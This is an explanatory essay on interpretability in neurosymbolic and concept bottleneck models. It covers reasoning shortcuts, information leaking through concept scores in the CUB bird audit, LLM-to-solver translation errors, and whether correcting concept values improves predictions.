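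For three binary digits, the suite's counts include the correct reading. With complete training data, 6 readings remain for the rule "all three digits are 1" and 24 for parity. We can reproduce these counts by assuming that each of the network's three outputs depends on a different digit, in any of the four ways above. There are 6 ways to match outputs to digits and 4³ ways to read the digits, which gives 384 readings. The first rule allows any matching but requires each digit to be read correctly, which leaves 6 readings. Parity also allows 0 and 1 to be swapped in any two of the three positions. Each matching then has 4 possible readings, one with no swap and three with a swapped pair, which gives 24.

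With only one training example, parity leaves 192 readings. For "all three digits are 1", a positive example leaves 48 readings and a negative example leaves 336. A designer could use such counts to choose rules and examples before spending money on training. The counter assumes that one can always recover the true symbols from the input, and it doesn't work for the real dashcam images in BDD-OIA.

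The suite therefore also includes artificial driving scenes with the same concepts and rules. Bortolotti and colleagues tested five systems on them and then tried the ambulance rule. The F1 scores below are out of 100.

| | Actions | Concepts | Actions with the ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 45 |
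| Ordinary network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

The bottleneck model had labels for some of its concepts in about 700 examples. The last two systems have no concept outputs, so their concept scores come from a kind of probe, which adds noise.

The hybrids' action scores fell by 18 and 10 points under the new rule, and the ordinary network's fell by 46. This supports the claim that a replaceable rule is useful, even when the network reads the symbols badly. But the best score under the new rule came from the network using CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, and this system has no explicit rule to replace. Good general vision may have mattered more here than readable symbols.

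### Ruling out the wrong readings

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. In the task with missing pairs, labels for two digits, 4 and 9, are enough in principle. If the network reads 4 correctly, *r* must be 6, which determines the other even digits. Reading 9 correctly does the same for the odd digits.

Marconato and colleagues found that these labels alone helped very little. The concept score stayed at 0.1 for DeepProbLog and 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks, and rose only to 21.5 with the semantic loss. Adding the entropy penalty raised the scores to 88.0, 98.6 and 41.5, respectively. The penalty probably helps because many shortcuts use only a few digits, and one of the DeepProbLog models used only three. The semantic loss benefited less, presumably because its network predicts the sum through a separate layer that doesn't have to follow the rule.

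Training therefore may not find a solution even when that solution is unique in theory. The experimenters had also chosen most of their settings by how well the models predicted the sums, as anyone without digit labels would have to.

Training on several tasks at once worked better. In a further experiment, the networks saw only the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). If they only had to add, they could read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4:

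1 + 0 = 1,  1 + 1 = 2,  0 + 4 = 4.

This reading fails if the network must also multiply, because it turns 0 × 2 into 1 × 1. Multiplication alone isn't enough, since 0 × 2 is 0 whatever the network takes the 2 to be. Only the correct reading satisfies both rules. The three methods had concept scores of 0 when they learned addition alone and between 38 and 78 when they learned multiplication alone, but all scored above 98 when they learned both together. It is hard to find a second task that separates the symbols a designer cares about. For the stop rule, a designer could add the ambulance's rule during training, given examples of ambulances in emergencies.

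Another remedy trains the network to reconstruct its input from the symbols, which discourages it from reading different things as the same symbol. For the parity of three digits, this reduces the number of readings from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. Also labelling one combination for each answer reduces it to 36. But on the sums with missing pairs, reconstruction alone left the concept score at or near zero for every method.

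More recently, He and Li (2025), whose work is described in the overview by Marconato and colleagues, studied when the rules and examples leave only one reading of the symbols. They treated the training set as a system of constraints. A model can learn the right symbols from final answers if and only if that system has one solution. If it has several, the remaining error depends on how much the solutions disagree, so a designer may still be able to trust a symbol on which they all agree.

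A designer can check whether any two symbols could be swapped without changing the rule's output. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies this condition, and the overview reports that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for symbols to have their intended meanings. For example, suppose a network reads two hand signs in rock-paper-scissors and a rule determines who wins. Swapping any two signs reverses the winner when those two meet, so the rule passes the check. But if the network reads rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, every winner is still correct. There are 27 ways to label the three signs if labels can repeat. Three of them always give the correct winner, and no single swap turns one of these into another.

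How the rule connects to the network also matters. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) puts the rules and constraints into a single matrix through which training signals can pass. The paper distinguishes systems that satisfy the constraints without doing the intended task from systems that learn the wrong symbols from biased data, and concludes that such design choices are critical for reducing both problems. But a better connection can't add information that is missing from the rule and the data. With the parity of two digits, for example, the swapped reading fits under any encoding of the rule.

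### Symbols that come with doubt

If the data fit two readings, a system could at least report the ambiguity. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that the system should give equal probability to all the readings that fit. For a picture with a pedestrian, the network might assign probability ½ each to "pedestrian, no red light" and "red light, no pedestrian".

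Many systems, including DeepProbLog in its usual form, estimate each symbol's probability independently, so they cannot be certain that at least one of two symbols is true while remaining unsure which. If the network gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of ½ each, the system treats "neither" as having probability ½ × ½ = ¼ and predicts "stop" with probability only ¾. Training penalises this, because the right answer is certainly "stop". The network can get the full score only by becoming certain of at least one symbol, even though the data don't determine which one is right. Its confidence therefore can't be used to detect a wrong symbol.

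The same paper lists three ways around the problem. One trains several networks that differ from one another and combines them. Another adds a penalty that pushes the network towards equal probabilities, and a third lets the network assign probabilities to combinations of symbols. The two readings of the pedestrian picture can then each have probability ½ while "stop" has probability 1.

This gives an engineer an idea of which symbols to label next, though it doesn't teach the network what a pedestrian is. The output also reflects the network's uncertainty more accurately. If an ambulance's system outputs "pedestrian or red light" because it can't distinguish them, the ambulance could make the safe choice and stop in either case.

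### When a language model writes the formal model

Some hybrid systems start from a written description instead of an image. A language model translates the description into a formal model, such as a logic program or a table of payoffs, and a solver computes the answer.

Lyu and colleagues introduced an early example, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, in 2023. According to *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), the language model turns a question into a chain of symbolic steps, which a Python interpreter, a logic engine or a planning program then executes. *Logic-LM* (2023) divides the work in a similar way and claims that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem is formulated correctly.

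*From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) applies the idea to games with GameInterpreter, a system that translates a game's description into a tree of moves with the payoffs at the end. The tree can also represent chance events and what each player doesn't know. GameInterpreter writes it in a form that Gambit, a widely used game theory program, can use to compute the Nash equilibria.

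Suppose our description of Anna and Ben's original game includes the sentence "If both go, they nearly crash, at a cost of 10." We mean that each driver loses 10, but a language model could reasonably take 10 as the total and give each driver a payoff of −5.

The solver would still find the two equilibria without randomness, in which one driver goes and the other waits. We can check each exactly with one comparison per driver, and both are also correct for the original game. But in the equilibrium with randomness, each driver now goes with probability ⅓ instead of 2/11, so the model predicts a near-crash in about 11% of encounters instead of 3%. Someone who asked only who might go first would still get the right answer, even though the table is wrong, much as the swapped digits give the right parity.

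A digit reader trained only on parity has no other source for the meaning of 0 and 1, whereas a language model has learned from text how people use words like "cost" and "each". It therefore has no particular reason to swap two symbols just because the rule treats them alike. But if developers then trained it only on whether the solver's final answer was right, a wrong table that gave the right answer would receive the same reward as a correct one, so shortcuts could return.

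### Errors in translation

Some translation errors are easy to notice. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* gives an example with the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. Any human reader would conclude that Harry gained knowledge. But if the translation leaves out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book, the solver returns "uncertain", because the rule applies only to people and books. That result makes the failure visible, whereas the misread crash cost produces a definite answer and no warning.

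*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also lists lost information and sensitivity to small translation errors as limits of solver-based methods. One method it describes translates the problem several times and takes the most common answer. If each translation is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two out of three will be right about 90% of the time. But the errors may well be correlated, because an ambiguous sentence can cause the same mistake in every translation.

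*HyperLogic* (2026) is a set of logic problems in Chinese with answers computed by a solver. Its creators compared independent translations by two different models, audited the results in several stages and had human experts review them. They still warn that shared misinterpretations may remain, and that a correct run of the solver doesn't guarantee an answer faithful to the original text.

These examples show how translations fail, but not how often a language model gets a payoff wrong when it translates a game. The error rate is likely to be higher for preferences than for stated rules. In the crash example, we can check the table against a number in the text. If the description only says that Anna is "in a hurry", the model has to choose how much a delay lowers her payoff, and several values may fit the text equally well.

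### Reasoning that nothing executes

A language model can also reason about the merge in ordinary prose instead of a formal model. It might explain that Anna should wait because a crash would be severe, and then predict that she waits. No solver computes the prediction from this explanation, although it looks as readable as a payoff table. Changing "severe" to "minor" in the text has no guaranteed effect on the prediction, whereas changing the −10 in the table has exactly the effect that the rules of the game imply.

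Researchers can still check individual claims. *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents* (2024) translates claims about payoffs from free text into queries for a solver. If the model wrote that going guarantees Anna more than waiting, the solver would reject the claim, because her worst payoff is −10 from going and −2 from waiting. The system then returns the correct values to the model as feedback. This catches false statements about the game, but the translation into queries can be wrong, and the prediction may not be based on the text even if every claim in it is true.

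It can even be hard to identify the verdict in a model's written reasoning. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) studies solvable and unsolvable math problems translated into French and Greek. It compares the written verdict on whether a problem is solvable with what a probe finds in the model's internal values. The verdict often changes partway through the written reasoning on unsolvable problems, so the researchers use another language model to decide which verdict dominates. They train the probe on whether each problem is solvable and treat its output as the model's belief, although the probe may only show that the information is present.

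## Whether the prediction depends only on the named quantities

In a concept bottleneck model, a photograph can affect the predicted species only through the concept scores. The prediction can still depend on more than the concepts, because a score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than whether the concept is present, and a classifier trained on the scores can use that extra information.

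### How a correct score can leak

Suppose two equally common species both have red wings. The model gives every bird of species A a "red wing" score of 0.92 and every bird of species B a score of 0.97. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it correctly classifies every bird as having red wings. But a cut-off of 0.95 separates the two species perfectly, even though their wings are the same colour.

We can measure this with mutual information. I(*U*; *V*) is the number of bits by which knowing *U* reduces our uncertainty about *V*. With two equally common species, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about which one is in the picture. The correct label, "red wing: yes", is the same for both and removes none of it. The score removes all of it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this excess *task leakage* and defines it as

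I(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > I(*C*ᵢ; *Y*),

where *Ĉ*ᵢ is the model's value for concept *i*, *C*ᵢ is the correct label and *Y* is the species. Leakage between concepts has the same form:

I(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > I(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ).

If species B has a long beak and species A a short one, the "red wing" score also reveals beak length, which the wing label doesn't. A correlation between red wings and long beaks isn't leakage by itself, because the correct labels contain the same information.

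Researchers can't compute these quantities exactly for real models because each concept's score is continuous and often made up of many numbers. They estimate the quantities or use a stand-in, such as a probe that predicts the species from the scores.

The definition also depends on which labels count as correct. In the usual version of the bird data, all photographs of a species share one list of 112 concept labels, and each species has its own list, so the list identifies the species. With 200 equally common species, that is 7.6 bits of information about the species, the most that any set of scores can contain. So a single score can leak under this definition, but all the scores together can't contain more information about the species than the labels do.

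### What the training method allows

The gap between 0.92 and 0.97 is harmless if the classifier never learns to use it. Under independent training, the classifier learns from the correct labels, which are 1 for both species, so it cannot learn from them to treat 0.97 differently from 0.92.

Under sequential training, the classifier learns from the scores the network produces, so it can find the threshold at 0.95. The network learned only to match the concept labels, so the gap in its scores is accidental. It may exist because species B has slightly brighter wings.

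Joint training encourages the network to create the gap. Suppose the classifier assigns species B a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−100(*s* − 0.945))), where *s* is the "red wing" score. At scores of 0.92 and 0.97, it then gives the right species a probability of about 92%. If we measure error as minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, using the gap instead of guessing between the species reduces the classification error from 0.69 to 0.08, a drop of 0.61. Using these scores instead of scores near 1 adds only about 0.06 to the concept error. The leak therefore lowers the total error unless λ, the weight that joint training gives to the concept error, is above about 11. A steeper classifier could use an even smaller gap.

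Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes this leak, because both species then get a 1. It also discards real uncertainty, such as a score of 0.6 for a wing half hidden by a branch.

But rounding can't remove information from the pattern of yeses and noes. A network could recognise the species from the head and output that species' list of concepts. The predicted species would still depend only on the scores, but the score for "red wing" would depend on the head instead of the wing. Rounding would change nothing because every score would already be 0 or 1. Independent training wouldn't prevent this either, since every score would match the concept label the network is trained to predict.

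### Two sets of labels for the same birds

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, looked for both problems in CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. For each photograph, one paid online annotator had recorded which attributes were present and how certain the annotator was of each answer. Koh and colleagues replaced these answers with the majority vote for the species. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets of labels agree on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Agreement rises to only 84% for the answers of which the annotators were most certain, which make up a little over half of the total.

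A network that correctly identified the concepts visible in each photograph should therefore match the species-level labels about 82% of the time, but the bottleneck models in the audit match them about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that such models must be predicting concepts typical of the species but not visible in the picture.

The 82% is probably too low as a limit, because single annotators make mistakes. On new photographs, bottleneck models trained on the per-photograph labels agree with those labels 80% of the time but with the species-level labels 84% of the time. This could be because the vote averages out annotators' errors or because the networks are recognising species. In about two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a concept marked absent in the species-level labels, so hidden body parts account for only the remaining third. Still, a network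 that used only visible evidence could reach 95% only if most of the disagreements were annotators' errors. That seems unlikely, because males and females of one species can have different plumage but share a label.

The choice of labels affects how well the concepts predict the species even more. When the auditors trained classifiers on the annotators' answers for each photograph, without the image itself, the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) gave a linear classifier the species-level labels instead, and it identified 100% of the birds from all 112 concepts and 85% from only 22. The species-level labels do so much better than a description of the bird in the picture because they work like a code number for the species.

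Common bottleneck models reach an accuracy of 70% or more. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the middle of a rough range, not a ceiling, because an image network can detect degrees of redness that a yes-or-no answer omits, and it doesn't share the annotators' mistakes. Accuracy above 37.5% therefore doesn't prove that a model is leaking, but a gap of more than 30 points needs an explanation.

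### Predicting the species from the scores alone

The auditors next tested whether the models' predictions could be recovered from their concept scores. For each model, they fitted one linear probe to the scores and another to the rounded scores, then compared the probes' accuracy with the model's own. One model was an ordinary bottleneck with joint training. The other was a *concept embedding model*, which shows the user one score per concept but predicts from 16 internal numbers per concept. The auditors also fitted a probe to these internal numbers. The table gives species accuracy in per cent.

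| | Model's own prediction | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on internal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Species-level labels** | | | | |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Concept embedding model | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| **Per-photograph labels** | | | | |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |
| Concept embedding model | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |

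With per-photograph labels, the concept embedding model identifies birds with an accuracy 15 percentage points higher than a linear classifier can reach using only the scores the model displays. A linear classifier on the model's internal numbers recovers the full accuracy, so a user who reads only the scores misses part of what determines the prediction.

The ordinary bottleneck shows a gap of 1 to 4 points. Saralajew and colleagues first read this as a sign of some path around the concepts, but add that it may come from the training procedure. The second explanation seems right, because an ordinary bottleneck has no path around the concepts. Its classifier was trained together with the network, while the probe was trained only on the finished scores.

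Rounding has almost no effect on the models trained with species-level labels, so they must tell species apart by the pattern of yeses and noes, like the network in the example that looks up a list. With per-photograph labels, rounding lowers the ordinary bottleneck by 5 points and the concept embedding model by 13, so small differences between scores matter more for these models.

The ordinary bottleneck trained on per-photograph labels also predicts the concepts poorly, with an average AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet the probe identifies the species of 57% of the birds from the same scores. Noisy labels lower the AUC, but they can't explain why the scores predict the species so much better than the annotators' own answers do.

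### Smaller patches, less information

To find out how species information gets into the scores, the auditors built a series of models, changing one part at a time. The most important part was how much of the image each score could use. An ordinary image network can use the whole photograph to score a beak. A BagNet computes each feature from one small square, so the auditors could limit every score to a patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels across in an image 224 pixels wide. They trained the models on species-level concept labels alone, except in the last row, and then fitted a probe to the scores.

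| What each score can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33-pixel patch | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17-pixel patch | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9-pixel patch | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| 33-pixel patch, joint training | 70.6 | 55.0 |

Moving from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowers concept accuracy by 5 points, but it lowers the accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores by 29 points. Saralajew and colleagues infer that most of the information about the species came from outside the patch that a concept needs. Part of the drop must instead come from losing evidence that some concepts do need, since no small patch shows a bird's overall shape or the pattern of a whole wing. They also acknowledge that replacing the network may have changed more than the patch size. They note that the resulting species accuracy of 43% is close to the 37.5%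 achievable from the annotators' answers, but the match is loose, since the same design trained on per-photograph labels reaches only 25%.

The last row is easier to interpret because it differs from the second row only in training. When the scores are also trained on errors in predicting the species, species accuracy rises by 12 percentage points, but concept error rises by 20. The example with 0.92 and 0.97 shows the same tradeoff on a much smaller scale.

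Information other than the named concepts could also reach the classifier through the length of the feature vector. A typical concept score is a dot product, equal to the length of the concept's weight vector times the length of the image's feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them. The angle measures how well the image matches the concept, but a longer feature vector makes every positive score larger, whatever the concept. In a separate test on a standard bottleneck, removing both lengths hardly changed concept accuracy (83% before, 82% after) but cut species accuracy from 40% to 3%. The lengths evidently mattered to the classifier, but the test doesn't show that they contained separate information about the species, because removing them also squeezes all scores into a narrow range, which could make the classifier harder to train.

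### Wings that the model reads from the head

Each score in the 33-pixel model comes from one patch, so the auditors could check which part of the bird produced it. CUB marks the positions of the beak, wings, tail and other parts, and they counted how often the highest-scoring patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct part.

| Concepts about the | Species-level labels | Per-photograph labels |
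|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model mostly predicts wing and body concepts from the head. Training doesn't discourage this, because every photograph of a species has the same label for "red wing" and the head is often the best clue to the species. Labeling each photograph separately reduces the problem, but the model still rarely uses the right region for tail and leg concepts. Limiting a score to a small patch therefore doesn't ensure that the patch shows the right body part.

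The auditors also blurred body parts to test how this changed the scores. If the model bases its "red wing" score on the wing, blurring the wing should lower that score more than blurring a random area does. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.44 on average, and blurring a random area lowered it by about 0.08. Much of the average drop for relevant parts came from the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their own concepts by only 0.14.

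In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.034, compared with 0.017 for a random blur. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Someone comparing the scores before and after would see almost no difference and could not use them to explain the new prediction.

A probability near 1 can hide changes in the network's internal value for a concept. If that value falls from 7 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.982, so the network may have responded to the missing wing more strongly than the score suggests. But the user sees the score, and would reasonably take 0.982 to mean that the wing is plainly visible.

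The audit covers one dataset, whose concept labels are unusually rough, but it gives strong evidence that good scores on both species and concepts can't establish that a model uses the concepts as a person would. The extent of this problem in other datasets will depend on how their creators made the labels.

### Concepts chosen at random

Many recent bottleneck models are built without annotators. A language model proposes the concepts, and a model trained on captioned pictures scores how well each image matches each phrase. A linear layer then learns to reproduce these scores from an image network's features, and a linear classifier predicts the label from the reproduced scores. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and in another test with words from an article on Roman law. The models still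 identified over 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set with 100 kinds of object.

If *h* is the vector of image features, the concept scores are *W*₁*h* and the prediction is *W*₂*W*₁*h*. The two matrices multiply into one, so the model is a linear classifier on the image features. Suppose there are two features and two meaningless concepts, with scores *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₁ − *h*₂. A classifier can recover *h*₁ by adding the scores and halving the result. With enough independent concepts, it can recover the features from any such mixture, whatever the concepts are called.

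Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear function inside the concept layer so that the matrices no longer merge. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings then lowers accuracy by about 25 points, from about 85% to about 60%. Their claim that this forces predictions to pass through the concepts seems too strong, because guessing would get only 1%, so meaningless scores still contain most of what the classifier needs.

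They also propose a check on the concepts before training. It takes the 100 concepts that best match an image, converts their match scores into probabilities and computes the entropy. The maximum is 4.61, and the entropy is lower when a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts average 3.66 and random strings 4.57. On CUB, the human-made attributes average 4.31 and random strings 4.55, so the check separates the two less clearly there. The check can flag a useless vocabulary, but a model can still leak information even if its vocabulary is good.

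### Paths around the concepts

Some designers deliberately give the classifier information beyond the concepts, usually because the list of concepts is incomplete. Their classifier computes *f*(*ĉ*, ψ(*x*)), where ψ(*x*) is a set of unnamed values that the network calculates from the input. If two species differ only in tail length and that isn't a listed concept, a strict model can't tell them apart except by leaking.

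Such a side channel can be as small as eight yes-or-no values, whose 256 combinations are enough to give each of the 200 species its own code. Marcou and colleagues added 20 such values to a bottleneck with 22 bird concepts. Their model identified 68% of the birds, against 48% for a bottleneck with rounded scores and no side channel. When they increased the number of added values to 500 and used ordinary training, correcting all the concepts hardly changed the accuracy, so the classifier was relying on the unnamed values.

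Accuracy alone can sometimes show that a model uses more than its concepts. In a collection of animal photographs with 50 classes, Marcou and colleagues kept only 9 of the 85 concepts. A linear classifier given the correct values of those 9 identified 76% of the animals, whereas their model, which also uses a linear classifier, identified 92% from the photographs. The additional information can't have come from the 9 labels. On the birds, the same comparison is inconclusive because the model's 68% accuracy is below the 85% achievable from the correct values of the 22 concepts.

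### The case for benign leakage

Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice, so Espinosa Zarlenga would rather control where the extra information goes than remove it. His formal definition of *benign leakage* assumes that we can split each concept's representation into a part *C̄*ᵢ that expresses the concept and a remainder *R*ᵢ, and it has two conditions.

- *Sufficiency* requires the remainders to contain everything about the answer that the concepts miss: I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The bar means "given", so the right-hand side is what the image *X* would still tell us about the species if we already knew the concepts.
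- *Localisation* requires the information about a concept to stay in that concept's own part: I(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ I(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ), where the subscript −*i* means all the other concepts.

Suppose there are four equally common species, one for each combination of red or brown wings and long or short tails. "Red wing" is the only named concept. It provides 1 bit of information about the species, and the photograph can provide 1 more through the tail length. If the remainder contains only the tail length, both conditions hold, because the remainder adds the missing bit and the named part still adds 1 bit beyond what the remainder provides.

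If the remainder also contains the wing colour, sufficiency still holds but localisation fails, because the named part adds nothing once we know the remainder. The classifier could then ignore "red wing", and a user who changed it might see no effect.

The leak with 0.92 and 0.97 is also a problem, because a single number encodes both the concept and the difference between the species. A user who replaces 0.92 with a definite 1 erases that difference.

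Espinosa Zarlenga's main evidence is the comparison, described earlier, of a strict bird classifier with a leaky one that has 500 free activations. By the usual measures, the leakage does no harm. The leaky classifier identifies 73.31% of the birds, compared with 47.61% for the strict one. Its AUC for the concepts is almost the same (93.65% against 93.90%), and the largest weights in the two classifiers are similar.

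However, these measures are not suited to detecting leakage. AUC measures only whether birds with a concept score higher than birds without it. The scores of 0.92 and 0.97 would not lower the AUC if every bird without red wings scored below both. Comparing only the large weights misses the combined effect of many small ones. If the five largest weights were 2 each and the 500 free activations had weights of 0.1, with every value between 0 and 1, the five could add at most 10 to a species' score and the 500 could add up to 50.

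The measures also do not show whether either model finds the concepts in the right place. Both models learned from species-level labels, and the audit's local model, trained with such labels, predicted wing concepts from heads. The AUC uses the same labels, so a model that recognised the species and output that species' list of concepts would score well. Similarity to the strict model is reassuring only if the strict model uses the concepts properly.

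Marcou and colleagues' result with correct labels also complicates the argument from incompleteness. If the correct values of 22 concepts are enough to identify 85% of the birds, missing concepts can't be the main reason why the strict model reaches only 48%. Most of the shortfall must come from predicting the listed concepts incorrectly, or from concepts that the photographs don't show. The free activations may therefore carry some information about the named concepts in a more usable form than the scores do. That would be a failure of localisation, and leakage would then be compensating for poor concept scores as well as for a short list of concepts.

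Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't measure localisation directly, which he considers intractable for large representations. He expects it to arise because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and using a corrected concept is simpler than storing a second copy of it elsewhere. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

The two conditions also don't restrict where the extra information comes from. The remainder could satisfy both by encoding the sea behind a gull instead of anything about the gull, and the model would then fail on a gull in a car park. He regards such shortcuts as a general problem for neural networks and leaves them aside. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign but argue that one has to find its source before deciding whether a given case is. Their position is more useful for auditing a model, since a side channel that encodes tail length and one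 that encodes the background could give the same accuracy on the test photographs.

### Who goes first

The trajectory game learner's predictions also depend on more than its inferred preferences. In Geiger and Straehle's merging experiments, the two networks that estimate who will merge first and when use only the past trajectory, not the inferred preferences. Together they have 116 hidden units, compared with 40 in the preference revelation net. The inferred preferences therefore help explain how fast the system expects Anna and Ben to drive once the order is settled, but not why it expects Anna to go first.

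We can see the consequence in the game with one speed per driver. Both drivers want to go at 30 m/s, all weights are 1, and whoever is in front should be 3 m/s faster. The two orders are then equally good for both drivers, so the preferences don't determine which order will happen. Suppose the order network gives "Anna first" a probability of 70%.

An engineer now lowers Anna's desired speed to 20 m/s to see what a slow driver would do. If Anna merges first, the solver predicts 24.3 m/s for her and 25.7 m/s for Ben, and each loses 37.6 units of utility. If Ben goes first, it predicts 22.3 m/s for her and 27.7 m/s for him, and each loses 10.9 units. Based on these utilities, both drivers would much prefer Ben to go first. But the forecast still assigns a 70% probability to "Anna first", because the order network takes only the past trajectory as input, and the engineer hasn't changed that.

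The forecast depends on the order and time of the merge as well as on the preferences. The order and time are named quantities that anyone can check against a recording, so in that sense the forecast still depends only on named quantities, and the problem is milder than relying on 500 unnamed activations. But a safety engineer would probably most like the preferences to explain who goes first.

The preferences themselves can also leak, as when a desired speed of 33 m/s reflects a lorry behind Anna. Training gives them no labels, so the only pressure on them is to produce good forecasts. In the small game, the equilibrium step doesn't constrain those forecasts at all. For any pair of speeds *a*1 and *a*2 with Anna in front, the desired speeds

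*v*1 = 2*a*1 − *a*2 − 3,  *v*2 = 2*a*2 − *a*1 + 3

make the solver return exactly that pair. A network that wanted to predict 24 m/s for Anna and 38 for Ben right behind her could do so by claiming that she wants to drive at 7 m/s and he at 55. This resembles the bottleneck with random strings, since a classifier or solver that can undo any encoding imposes no meaning on it.

The real system is more restrictive. A few preferences have to account for seven seconds of movement, so most trajectories aren't the equilibrium of any game it can represent. The version with more prior knowledge also limits desired speed, which would rule out 7 and 55. Within those limits, a network could still use a desired speed to store whatever information improves the forecast.

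In Geiger and Straehle's general design, the net that assigns probabilities can take the preferences, the equilibria and each driver's utility as inputs, which could make the order depend more on the preferences. Lowering Anna's desired speed could then make "Anna first" less likely. But the net that selects the candidate orders would still use only the past trajectory, so if it had excluded "Ben first", no change to the preferences would restore it.

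## Whether correcting a named quantity improves the prediction

Suppose a radiologist notices that a model has mistaken a blemish on a knee x-ray for a bone spur. She changes "bone spur" from present to absent, leaves the other clinical variables alone, and reruns the second part of the model to get a new severity grade. Replacing an estimated quantity and recomputing the prediction is called an intervention.

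Koh and colleagues made interventions a central argument for concept bottleneck models in 2020. They point out that an intervention changes the model's value for a concept, not the patient's knee, so a correction can help even if the concept doesn't cause the answer. For example, swelling doesn't cause arthritis, but if the two usually occur together, giving the model the correct value for swelling can still make its arthritis grade more accurate.

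Intervenability is based on correcting a model's concept scores, and Espinosa Zarlenga values it as a test of how the model uses its concepts. If the model uses them as an expert would, its accuracy should rise as someone corrects more of them. Corrections would do nothing if the scores had no connection to the prediction, and they might make predictions worse if the model used the concepts differently from an expert.

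### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues simulated human corrections by taking the correct values from the labels in their datasets. For the knee x-rays, they measured how much correcting each concept on its own improved the predicted grades on held-out examples, then corrected the concepts that helped most first. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root mean squared error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on grades that run from 0 to 3.

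This result suggests that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. Most of the correct concept values came from a single radiologist, whereas two had read each x-ray for the grade and settled major disagreements with a third radiologist's help. Koh and colleagues say that more careful studies with people are needed to establish the benefit of combining radiologist and model.

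The effect of corrections depended on how the model was trained. The independently trained model had a slightly higher error than the others before any corrections (0.435 against 0.418), but the lowest error after all ten. This is likely because its second part was trained on correct concept values, while the other models' second parts were trained on the network's own estimates. In one jointly trained model with very little weight on the concept labels, replacing the estimates with correct values slightly increased the error.

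When Koh and colleagues replaced the small network that computes the grade with a linear formula, corrections helped less, even though the models were about equally accurate without them. They didn't know why. A model's accuracy on concepts and final answers therefore isn't enough to predict how much corrections will help.

For the birds, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, because someone who sees that a wing is red also knows that it isn't black. They chose the groups in random order and had to correct several to produce a large gain. In the sequential and joint models, the classifier uses raw concept scores with no fixed value for "yes" or "no", so they entered a score near the top or bottom of the range seen in training. A joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but without corrections it misidentified 22.4% of the birds, compared with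 19.9% for the joint model that used raw scores.

The bird results probably overstate the benefit of corrections, because the corrected values are species-level labels, which together identify the species. Besides fixing a mistake, each correction therefore gives the model information about the species. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic, and they didn't use the species' values for body parts hidden in the photograph. The knee results are better evidence because each x-ray has its own concept labels.

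### When a true correction does harm

Suppose the right answer is the sum of two quantities, *c*1 + *c*2. The true values are 1 and 0, but the network estimates 0 and 1.

| | *c*1 | *c*2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network's estimates | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After correcting *c*1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After correcting both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original answer is right because the two errors cancel. Correcting only *c*1 removes one error and makes the answer wrong, even though the rule is exactly right and there is no side channel. Training on final answers alone makes cancelling errors more likely, because it rewards any pair of estimates that has the right sum.

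A learned classifier can also fail when a partial correction gives it a combination of values that it never saw in training. This may happen if someone changes "black wing" to "yes" but leaves "red wing" at "yes". Correcting all the wing colours together avoids this problem, but someone using a model with 112 concepts will rarely check them all, so most corrections will be partial.
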